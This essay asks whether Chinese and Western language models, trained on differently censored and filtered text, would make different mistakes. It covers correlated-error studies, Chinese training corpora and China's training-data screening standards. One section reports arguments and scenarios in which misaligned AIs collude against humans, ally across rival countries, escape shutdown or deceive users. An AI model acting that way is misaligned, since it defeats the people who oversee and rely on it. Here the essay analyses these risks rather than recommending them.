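# Chinese-language web data, state content rules and the differences between Chinese and Western AI models

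## Why would different training text make AI models fail differently?

A large language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns languages, facts, opinions and mistakes from the enormous quantities of text its developers train it on, most of it from the public web. Most of the well-known models come from companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Chinese companies draw on a Chinese-language web from which state censors remove material, and they filter what they collect under state rules. They also use much of the same English text as other developers.

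This mixture of separate and shared material matters for AI safety. If Chinese and Western (in practice mostly American) models learned from different text, they might make mistakes on different occasions, and people could use each model to catch the other's mistakes. Whether this would work depends on how text gets into a model and on the kind of mistake.

### How developers turn web pages into a chatbot

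The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first gather raw text from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format, producing a collection called a corpus. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages.

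Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its weights) to make the real continuation more likely. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions.

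Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and adjust its weights to favor the answers they prefer. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web access, and often a separate filter that blocks certain questions or answers.

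Pretraining teaches a model to predict how text continues, so a corpus that repeats a false claim often enough pushes the model towards repeating it. If the corpus leaves an event out, the model has nothing from which to learn about it. Models pretrained on corpora with different falsehoods and gaps should therefore make different errors.

That reasoning holds for one kind of error. A model can also fail because a problem is hard, such as long multiplication, or because post-training rewarded the wrong thing, such as code that passes its tests without doing the job. There is no obvious reason why the language or politics of the training text would change either kind of failure.

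### Where a difference can enter

Chinese and Western models can come to differ at four points between an author writing a text and a chatbot user reading an answer influenced by it.

Training text first differs on the web itself, through what people write and what censors delete. If a censor deletes a post before anyone archives it, an American company that collects Chinese web pages will miss it just as a Chinese company does. Web censorship therefore creates a clearer difference between Chinese and English text than between Chinese and Western models.

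Each developer then collects and filters text, choosing how much of each language to include, which sites to trust and what to discard. All developers filter for quality, but those in China must also follow what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed regulations on AI.

Post-training can make models respond differently even if they were trained on the same text, because the people who write the examples and rate the answers may teach one model to discuss a subject and another to decline. The model that declines may still contain the information.

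Companies add filters to the finished product last, and these don't change the model itself. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, a user can run it on another machine without the company's filter.

Whether two models differ in their training text or only in their product filters matters a good deal when comparing them to catch mistakes. A gap in the training text can change what a model is able to get right. A product filter changes what the user sees, so two models that differ only in their filters should make the same mistakes on every subject the filters ignore.

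### The argument from diversity

The hope that differences between AI models will improve safety rests on three claims. The first is that many AI systems are safer than one, provided they do not all fail together. The second is that models trained on different text fail differently. The third is that Chinese and Western models are the pair most likely to fail differently. Different people have defended different claims.

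If two checks each miss one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault about once in a hundred. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise points out that ten safety techniques with perfectly correlated failures protect no better than one.

A comment in the forum thread *genericmodel's shortform* applies the same arithmetic to the United States and China, using two invented companies, one American and one Chinese, from AI 2027, a fictional forecast of a race to build superhuman AI. If each company has a probability p of building a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend), then both do so with probability p². That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.81 when p is 0.9. The comment attributes to AI 2027 a p close to 1, so even on the comment's own terms, the chance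 that both fail may be only slightly lower than the chance that one does. The formula also holds only if the two failures are independent, which is unlikely for companies in the same race that take the same shortcuts with similar methods. If whatever spoils one AI also spoils the other, the probability that both are misaligned is p.

There is some older evidence for the claim about training text. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that when separate decision systems share training data, they appear more likely to fail the same individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) places this finding in a line of work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who formalized the idea in 2021, showed that a scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker can leave society worse off when everyone adopts it, because its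 failures then coincide. The finding about shared data does not show that Chinese and Western models would fail independently if trained on separate data, as some hope. Other things the models share may be enough to make their failures coincide.

Pairing a Chinese model with a Western one has a clear appeal because they differ in language, in censors and regulators, and in the companies that build them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a similar point. TechCentral.ie reports his view that developers build each AI assistant in a slightly different cultural and social setting, that none can be relied on for the truth, and that having many of them gives balance, as a plural press does. LeCun's concern there is one-sided information, and such variety is less obviously a remedy for an AI that deceives its users.

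Others defend variety among AIs without mentioning China. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that AIs can collude more easily when they are few, similar and free to communicate, and less easily when they have different histories, knowledge and objectives. Any one of several diverse critics might then expose a deceptive plan. This is probably the most careful version of the argument, but most of the diversity Drexler describes comes from designers, who assign the systems opposing roles, restrict their communication and give each one different information. A different pretraining corpus would be a small part of such a scheme.

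King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that Hector Zenil and colleagues offer a proof that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment of a sufficiently general AI. They propose an ecosystem of partly aligned systems that restrain each other's extremes. In their experiment, they gave models different roles, some putting human welfare first and some the environment, then challenged them with provocative ethical questions. Open models shifted more easily and produced a wider range of views, which the team counts as resilience. It could equally be a weakness, since people can corrupt such models as easily as they can correct them. The variety also came from the roles in the prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of training text.

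Mark Zuckerberg makes a political argument for spreading superintelligence widely in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", so wide distribution is the safe course, rather than perfecting a single benevolent superintelligence. In the same essay, he wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead, so he is not quite proposing a balance between American and Chinese AI.

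### The case against relying on many AIs

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg has replaced the question of whether people can control these systems with the question of who owns them. If nobody can control one such system, distributing more of them does not obviously help.

A harder objection is that AIs that fail differently could still cooperate against humans. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by setting the factions against each other. Once the sociopaths can simply take the treasure, they have every reason to stop fighting and split it. On this view, two AIs with quite different unwanted goals could both gain from a deal that leaves humans out. The AI Futures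 Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a misaligned American AI allies with the leading Chinese one.

Drexler would reply that collusion depends on conditions that designers can prevent. That seems right for systems within one laboratory's architecture, but it is much less clear for AIs in rival countries, where no single designer controls how they interact.

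Even an honest AI may be unable to stop a dishonest one. *“Redundant” AI alignment* uses a simple model in which a rogue AI escapes shutdown only if it is the most capable AI. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that the most capable AI goes rogue, and adding other AIs does not reduce it unless more capable AIs are less prone to go rogue. One ending of AI 2027 fits this model. The American AI is loyal to its overseers and the Chinese AI is not, but the outcome is tolerable because the American AI is stronger and can strike a bargain. If the Chinese AI were stronger, the same difference in loyalty would be far more dangerous.

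Anthropic has also found that groups of AI agents, set up as a consultancy and as a software team, reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. This is evidence against the idea that AIs are safer simply because there are more of them. But these agents worked together on a shared task, so the result is weaker evidence about an AI whose only job is to check another.

These objections mostly concern future systems with goals of their own. Cross-checking present models requires only that one model be right when the other is wrong. The forum post *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* says that safety in a group of AIs "requires only that their failure modes are not perfectly correlated". That standard is too low for cross-checking, because almost nothing is perfectly correlated and the value of a second model depends on how weak the correlation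 is.

### Four things that "diversity" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four kinds of difference between models. Models can give different political answers, for instance on the status of Taiwan. Their answers can reflect different moral values, such as how much weight they give to family duty against individual choice. They can differ in knowledge, so that one supplies a fact the other lacks. They can also make different errors, either by getting different questions wrong or by giving different wrong answers to the same question.

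LeCun and Zuckerberg focus mainly on opinions and values, as did the King's College experiment. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that diversity of values allows bargains between people who care about different things and plausibly improves reflection, but also makes conflict more likely. For cross-checking, a model with different politics is useful only if it also makes different errors, which requires different knowledge where the errors come from ignorance.

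The evidence so far suggests that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Being from the same company raised that agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more, and in the paper's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak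 ones from the same company. If this pattern holds generally, a second model's opinion becomes less useful as models improve.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs from 23 AI models, which also showed substantial overlap in failures. The likely reason is that the hard parts of a problem are hard for all programmers and models, whatever material they learned from.

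Still, the errors are not identical, though how reassuring that is depends partly on judgement. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found that their successes and failures correlated at between about 0.38 and 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always coincide. It presents this as useful variety. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.53 between different families of models that interpret images, which is within the same range, but calculated that its 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models chosen for measured differences in behaviour gave fewer shared wrong answers, and that counting companies or model families can overstate the real variety. Counting the countries that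 models come from may overstate it too.

None of these studies was designed to compare Chinese and Western models, but *SWORD* (2026) includes both. It tests Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's LLaMA and models from the French company Mistral on true and distorted facts in several languages. In English, the statements that each model judged correctly overlapped heavily throughout. Some of that overlap is expected if the models are right most of the time.

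Two models can differ on political questions and still make the same mistakes on other subjects. If someone asks a Chinese chatbot and an American one what happened in Beijing in June 1989, the Chinese one may decline to answer while the American one gives an account. The same person might then ask both a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, a subject in which Chinese censors have no evident interest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put such questions to 15 models and found that those that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The 87% is an average over the models tested, not a figure for Chinese and American pairs, but it suggests that the two chatbots could easily choose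 the same wrong answer. Anyone who had taken their different responses about 1989 as a sign of independent judgement would then trust that answer more because both gave it.

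## Where do Chinese developers get their text, and how much is shared with Western ones?

Chinese text is scarce in the form that developers want. When Chinese developers have less of it, their models must learn more from the same English text and code as Western models, which weakens the case for expecting Chinese and Western models to make different mistakes.

### How much Chinese is there on the web?

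Estimates of the Chinese share of the web range from about 1% to 19%, largely because they count different things. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), from the web technology survey company W3Techs, puts Chinese at 1.3% of websites in August 2026, up from 1.1% a year earlier. English has 49.5%, and Polish and Turkish also rank above Chinese. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages and English at 20%.

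W3Techs samples the million most visited websites and gives each a single language. OBDILCI's *English@Web* argues that this method exaggerates English. Facebook, which people read in many languages, counts as an English site, and so may a Chinese site whose home page has English buttons or returns an English error message. The objection seems fair, but it explains only a small part of the gap between the two organizations' figures for Chinese. OBDILCI puts Chinese at just 2.8% of pages on the same list of sites. Its figure reaches 19% when it covers the whole web, which is too big for anyone to count directly.

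OBDILCI gets its higher figure from a model, and defends it partly on the grounds that, in its experience, a language's share of web content is rarely less than half or more than twice its share of internet users. Chinese speakers are 17.4% of users, so a content share of 1.3% looks implausible. But this rule may not hold for China, because so much of what Chinese people write online goes into apps instead of web pages. *What languages does the web speak?*, by the data company Dataprovider, gives a figure between the two, with roughly 10% of websites in Chinese.

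The most useful figure for training a model is the Chinese share of Common Crawl, the public web archive. Common Crawl uses software to identify the main language of each page, and about 5% of pages are in Chinese. It acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. But 5% is still a lot of text. One monthly archive from 2018 held about 2.7 billion pages, so 5% would be more than 130 million.

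None of these figures measures how much text comes from China, because some Chinese-language pages come from Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere, and some pages from China are in English. According to W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026), 32.8% of the sites hosted in China are in English, though the misclassification that OBDILCI describes may inflate that number.

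### Text that crawlers cannot reach

Crawlers, which are programs that follow links from one web page to the next and save what they find, work badly in China because much of the writing there is inside apps. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reports that WeChat and Douyin do not share data with outside developers. WeChat is a messaging app on which many Chinese writers and companies also publish articles, and Douyin is the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. AI companies that don't own such a platform have to use lower-quality text.

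Tencent, which runs WeChat, and ByteDance, which runs Douyin, both build language models. If they train on posts, articles and comments from their own apps, their models could learn slang, local news and practical advice that neither DeepSeek nor an American company can collect. How much of this text they use is not public. Any such advantage would set them apart from other Chinese developers as much as from Western ones. Because censors police these apps too, the extra text would probably improve a model's knowledge of everyday life more than its knowledge of forbidden subjects.

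Pierson and Wang write in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis from August 2026, that China has a lot of data, but that separate government departments and companies keep it to themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told them that Chinese laboratories therefore struggle to find enough useful data, and that this is one reason they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

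Books are getting harder to use as well. The Next Web found that Huaxia Publishing House had printed a warning in a new translation forbidding anyone to train AI on it. The same article contrasts this with Anthropic's Project Panama, in which the company bought millions of physical books and destroyed them to scan them. If that account is right, part of the difference between Chinese and Western corpora comes from private Western material and would exist even without Chinese censorship.

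Text is also lost when a website closes, unless someone has already copied its pages. Common Crawl's archives, which anyone can use, go back to 2008 and preserve some of the older Chinese web. A company with its own old crawls may hold pages that a newcomer can no longer collect.

### The public Chinese corpora

Collecting and cleaning web text is expensive, so several Chinese institutes and companies publish corpora for others to download. Huawei Cloud's *Obtaining Source Data*, a guide for customers who want to build models, lists many of them with their sizes. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes another set, from the open-source company OpenCSG. The table gives sizes in bytes or in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes one at a time) and includes one English corpus for comparison.

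| Corpus | Builder | Size | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) 3.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | about 1,000 GB | Chinese |
| CCI 3.0-HQ, a filtered subset | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 500 GB | Chinese |
| IndustryCorpus2 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 3.2 TB | 1 TB Chinese, 2.2 TB English |
| Fineweb-edu-chinese | OpenCSG | about 200 billion tokens | Chinese |
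| Fineweb-edu-chinese-v2 | OpenCSG | 420 billion tokens | Chinese |
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face (American) | 1.3 trillion tokens | English |

WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls") is probably the best known Chinese corpus. Pierson and Wang call it the largest dataset China has put on international download sites. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It covers history, law, medicine, literature, sports and current events, and also has editions in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

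The corpora contain less distinct text than their number suggests, because builders reuse each other's work. OpenCSG made the second version of its corpus entirely from older ones. IndustryCorpus2 supplied 19.8% of the samples, CCI 3.0 14.8%, WanJuan 10.1%, and five other collections the rest. Two Chinese companies that choose different public corpora may therefore train on many of the same pages.

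Much of the text is also of poor quality. To build the second version, Yu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model rate the educational value of a million samples on a scale of 0 to 5. They then trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings, used it to score the whole collection and discarded anything below 3. Only about 17.5% of the source text passed, and the largest group, 40.8%, scored between 1 and 2. The team also looked for good passages on which to base synthetic textbooks, but the Chinese web text often consisted of advertisements, so they used an online encyclopedia, a question-and-answer site and technical blogs instead.

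The filter seems to help. A small model trained on the first version of the corpus scored higher on two Chinese knowledge tests than one trained on a random sample of the unfiltered text. The filtering method came from Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, which selects English pages for educational value. Chinese and Western developers can therefore share a standard for good text even where the text itself differs. A filter that selects textbook-like writing will tend to favor the same subjects and discard the same kinds of informal writing in both languages.

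IndustryCorpus2 is more direct evidence that Chinese and Western developers share text. A Chinese state-supported institute built it for use in Chinese industries, from medicine to law, yet it is about 69% English by volume. Its builders drew on open collections of code and mathematics and on the Pile, a well-known Western corpus that includes a filtered part of Common Crawl. Huawei's guide for its customers is further evidence. The first general-purpose corpus it recommends is the English FineWeb-Edu, and for code it recommends the American sites GitHub and Stack Exchange, along with Gitee, GitHub's Chinese counterpart.

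### The state as a supplier

Chinese officials and academics regard the shortage as a national problem. Li, Feng and Huang (2024) judged in *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models* that Chinese corpora fell short in both quantity and quality, and proposed a national platform to manage them. Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* that analysts see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips, which are subject to US export restrictions.

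Some of the interest in Chinese corpora is political. Li Dong, a librarian at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* ("Thoughts on building a Chinese AI corpus with Chinese characteristics for the new era", 2024) that the political leaning of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus. He wanted the state to coordinate a public corpus with the correct political direction, built for both Chinese and foreign users.

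The state's own text collections are small, however. A few months after China issued its 2023 rules on generative AI, a committee tied to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released an officially approved dataset of 50 billion tokens in 100 million items. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had used about 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3, and that Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The approved dataset would be less than 0.3% of the 18 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, so it could hardly determine what such a model learns. It might have more influence if a developer repeated it many times or used it late in training, when a small amount of text can change a model's answers substantially.

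Later releases have changed little. In September 2026 the Cyber Security Association of China published version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which is 120 GB according to TMTPost's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026), about an eighth the size of CCI 3.0. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) had launched a more specialized corpus, AoCang, in July, containing research papers, patents and scientific books. *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of local governments, finds that the opening of public corpora is still at an early, exploratory stage.

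The National Data Administration, the government agency responsible for data policy, is making the biggest effort. Its *Implementation Plan* (2026), a draft from April, sets a goal of having high-quality datasets in key industries by the end of 2028. The draft calls for companies at the head of supply chains to share their data and for experts to do more of the labeling. It would also "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which could make available books and articles that publishers now restrict. The agency issued the final plan in June. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reports that it covers fields from farming and finance to self-driving cars and robots, and includes images, audio and video as well as text and code.

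*China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (Zhu, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, puts their total volume at more than 1,565 petabytes by the end of June 2026, up over 60% in three months. That is about 1.5 million times the size of CCI 3.0, so nearly all of it must be something other than ordinary web text, presumably video, scans and machine readings. These datasets could give Chinese models an advantage in running a factory or controlling a robot, but they would do much less to change a chatbot's training text on history or medicine. A plan for 2028 is also weak evidence about the models people use in 2026.

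State-supplied text could even increase the overlap between Chinese and Western training data. China gives away WanJuan and other corpora on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Pierson and Wang report that the plan calls for sharing datasets worldwide. An American company that needs more Chinese text can download these corpora as easily as a company in Hangzhou can, and its training data would then reflect any political selection made in compiling them.

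### What developers disclose about the mixture

Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, collected what five Chinese developers had published about their pretraining text. The disclosures are thin:

| Model | Pretraining size | What the developer has said about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 18 trillion tokens | Web documents, encyclopedias, books and code, with "a significant portion" in English and Chinese |
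| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion tokens | Coverage "beyond English and Chinese"; sources unclear |
| InternLM3 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 4 trillion tokens | Chinese and English web pages make up 86.46%, mainly from Common Crawl |
| Yi-1.5 (01.AI) | 3.1 trillion tokens | English and Chinese, 80% from Common Crawl |
| Baichuan2 | 2.6 trillion tokens | Web pages, books, papers and code; languages unclear |

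Some of these descriptions are of an earlier version of the same model, since developers often publish nothing new about their data when they update one. None gives separate percentages for Chinese, English and code. The InternLM figure comes closest, but it combines Chinese and English web pages, so the English portion could be the same size as the Chinese or ten times as large.

Because the Common Crawl archive is public, Western developers had access to about four fifths of the text behind Yi, including its Chinese part. InternLM's web pages came "mainly" from the archive. If that means more than half of them, the archive supplied at least 43% of InternLM's total text. Shared books, papers and code would raise both figures. Western developers have used the archive for years. Common Crawl lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the training corpora derived from it, along with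 a processing method from Meta.

Qwen2.5's developers don't say what percentage of its training text is Chinese, but a rough estimate is possible from public data. OpenCSG's 420 billion tokens passed a filter that kept about 17.5% of the available text, so the whole unfiltered pool would be about 2.4 trillion tokens, ignoring duplicates and differences in length. Even if Alibaba had trained on the whole pool once, it would have made up only about 13% of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens. The rest would have come from English and other languages, code, synthetic text or Chinese text that the public corpora do not contain. Alibaba probably has a good deal of Chinese text outside those corpora, and developers can also repeat their best text, so the true Chinese share may be well above 13%. It still seems unlikely that Chinese makes up most of the corpus.

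Developers with access to the same archive can still train on different pages. If two developers each kept a random 17.5% of it, only 17.5% of what either kept would also be in the other's corpus. In practice they would share far more, because developers look for clear, informative writing and some use nearly the same filter. But a Chinese developer also has to remove what state rules forbid, and each company decides how much weight to give each language. A reasonable estimate is that more than half of a typical Chinese model's pretraining text was also available to Western developers, and that a smaller share went into both groups' models. Nobody outside the companies can calculate that smaller share.

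The overlap is probably lopsided as well. A Chinese developer can collect most of the open English web, while a Western developer who relies on Common Crawl gets the 5% of its pages that are in Chinese, including news that the Chinese state scripted or selected, and little from inside the apps. A Chinese model would therefore be more likely to have facts from the Chinese web that a Western model lacks than a Western model would be to have English-language facts that no Chinese developer could have collected. The exceptions are facts that Chinese rules exclude and those found only in private Western material such as scanned books.

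Major developers on both sides do not publish the information needed to measure the overlap. Yu and colleagues note that the Chinese models Qwen2, DeepSeek and GLM rely on proprietary data, and Wang and colleagues call DeepSeek "extremely terse" about its recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora either. Measuring the overlap would require lists of the web addresses each company kept after filtering and the number of times each text appeared in training. The existing percentages describe models from 2024 or earlier, and companies may since have replaced much of their web text with synthetic text and outputs from other models.

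### What language skills reveal about the text

Researchers without access to the training corpora can look for evidence of their contents in how the finished models perform. Wang and colleagues tested six Chinese and four Western open-weight models on 21 languages and written varieties, reasoning that a model's strengths reflect what its developers chose to collect. If Chinese companies had drawn heavily on local material, their models should do better than Western ones in the languages of China, including those of minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans.

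Their first test used a measure called Information Parity. It takes 997 English sentences and professional translations of them, and compares how well the model predicts each version:

Information Parity = NLL(English text) / NLL(translated text)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. A language that the model predicts as well as English scores 1, and one it predicts badly scores much lower. For each language, the team averaged the scores of the Chinese models and of the Western models. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.93. In a second test, with 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, it was 0.99 for the models trained to follow instructions. Both groups did well in French and German and badly in Tibetan, but the Chinese models were clearly better in Mandarin.

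A correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence of shared text than it looks. The web has far more French than Tibetan, so any developer who collects widely will produce a model that is better at French, even if no two developers save the same page. The sentences and passages were also originally written in English, and two models can be equally good at a language after training on quite different text in it. The correlation does rule out the possibility that Chinese developers trained their models on a radically different selection of languages than Western developers did.

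In a third test, the models had to name the language of texts from Chinese minority-language websites. None was good at recognizing Kazakh in the script used in China, and most failed on Uyghur. Meta's Llama 3 did best on Uyghur. Chinese companies have easier access to Uyghur speakers, publishers and archives than Meta does, so their models' failure suggests the companies had made little use of that access.

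Wang and colleagues suggest that international benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, push companies towards the same choices. DeepSeek reported R1's results on ten English benchmarks and three Chinese ones. A company that wants to score well on them has good reason to collect English text and little to gain from Uyghur text.

The models in this study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the six Chinese models was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, and the team left it out of its main comparisons between the groups. Larger models from companies with their own platforms might look more distinct, but those companies often keep their best models closed, and Information Parity requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The test is therefore hardest to run on Tencent's and ByteDance's closed models, where the text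 from WeChat and Douyin would be most likely to show.

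## What do China's rules require of training data?

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must screen their training text, in English as well as Chinese, for material the state forbids. The rules set sample sizes and pass rates, but each company decides which pages contain forbidden material. How much the rules make Chinese training text differ from Western text therefore depends a good deal on how companies apply them.

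### From the Interim Measures to two national standards

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require developers to make sure that their training data is lawful. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central regulators issued the Measures in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). They took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship, in which companies have to remove forbidden content themselves and the CAC can fine them or shut them down if they don't.

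The Measures do not explain how to check a corpus of trillions of words. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, filled that gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In April 2025 the government issued a revised version as a national standard, GB/T 45654 (the "services standard"), published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). A companion standard, GB/T 45652 (the "data standard"), deals only with training data and was published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Both standards took effect on November 1, 2025.

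The basic procedure has changed little since the first draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), but some revisions affect which text developers may use. Both that draft and the 2024 document barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. Read broadly, this would rule out all of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which Pan and Xu say has been blocked since 2015. The data standard and the training-data chapter of the services standard have no such clause. Forbidden subjects are still barred whatever the source, but a harmless article on a blocked site now seems to be allowed.

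The final data standard is stricter than its draft. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), required developers to identify risky content, record it and filter it adequately. The final text adds a limit on how much forbidden material a source may contain and requires separate screening tools for each language.

### Screening one source

Suppose a company wants to collect the two million pages of a Chinese discussion forum. It must first examine a random sample, whose size the services standard does not fix. If the company reads 1,000 pages and finds "illegal and unhealthy" information, the official term, on 38 of them, the rate is 3.8%. This is below the 5% limit, so the company may collect the forum. It must then sample the collected pages. If 46 out of 1,000 contain such information, or 4.6%, it can still use the forum. If 51 do, it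 must give up all two million pages, including the harmless ones.

If 4.6% of the forum's pages are bad, it contains about 92,000 bad pages. The company has to filter every page, using methods such as keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. If the filter catches 90% of the bad pages and wrongly removes 2% of the good ones, about 1.88 million pages remain, and roughly 9,200 of them are bad. The filter also removes about 38,000 good pages, perhaps because they contain a listed word.

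Two more checks apply to the company's whole text collection, which in this example is just the forum. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random pages, and at least 96% must pass. In a sample of 4,000, at most 160 may fail, and about 20 would fail in this example. Software then examines at least a tenth of the collection, about 188,000 pages, and at least 98% must pass, so it may flag at most about 3,760.

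These limits are loose. With no filtering at all, about 184 of the 4,000 pages would fail, and a filter that caught only one bad page in seven would reduce the expected number to 159. Neither standard stops a company from running the machine check with the same keywords and classifiers it used for filtering. These would mostly miss the same pages again, so the machine check can be less strict than it looks.

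Pass rates also do little to control rare subjects. If one page in 10,000 mentioned the 1989 killings in Beijing, a company could keep every such page and still pass, since the 4,000 pages read by hand would probably include none of them. The keywords the company puts in its filter have far more effect on whether a model can learn about such an event from its training text.

The result also depends on what the company counts as a source, which under the services standard can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. A dissident news site tested by itself would probably exceed the 5% limit. But if the site supplied only one page in a thousand of a large open dataset, the dataset could pass, and the site's pages would then only have to get through the filter.

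The data standard gives companies a reason to define sources broadly. It requires several sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text, far fewer than the number of sites in a web corpus. The drafters may have meant a looser rule, because the part of the standard on inspections refers to each *kind* of source.

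### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

Both standards define forbidden training data by a list of 29 risks, which the services standard divides into four groups. The last column of the table shows how many keywords a company should have for each risk in the group.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | At least 200 |
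| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | At least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorized use of a person's likeness | No minimum |

Only three of the 29 are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. A few others are broad enough to be used politically. "False and harmful information" could cover an accurate report that the government denies, and another item covers any other content prohibited by law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the Georgetown University research center's introduction to the draft data standard, notes that "safety" in these documents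 includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from harm.

Counting categories doesn't show how much text each one removes. The web has a great deal of pornography and personal information, and probably much less incitement to overthrow the Chinese state, so most of what a Chinese developer discards may have nothing to do with politics. Western developers remove some of the same material, so the filtering specific to Chinese corpora probably affects a small share of the text, though it could remove nearly everything on a particular subject.

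The full keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week. The minimums in the table account for only 2,500 of them (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), and the company chooses the rest. The standard supplies no keywords, so two companies could both comply and still delete different pages, particularly if one lists the names of people and events and the other lists slogans.

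### Foreign text and other languages

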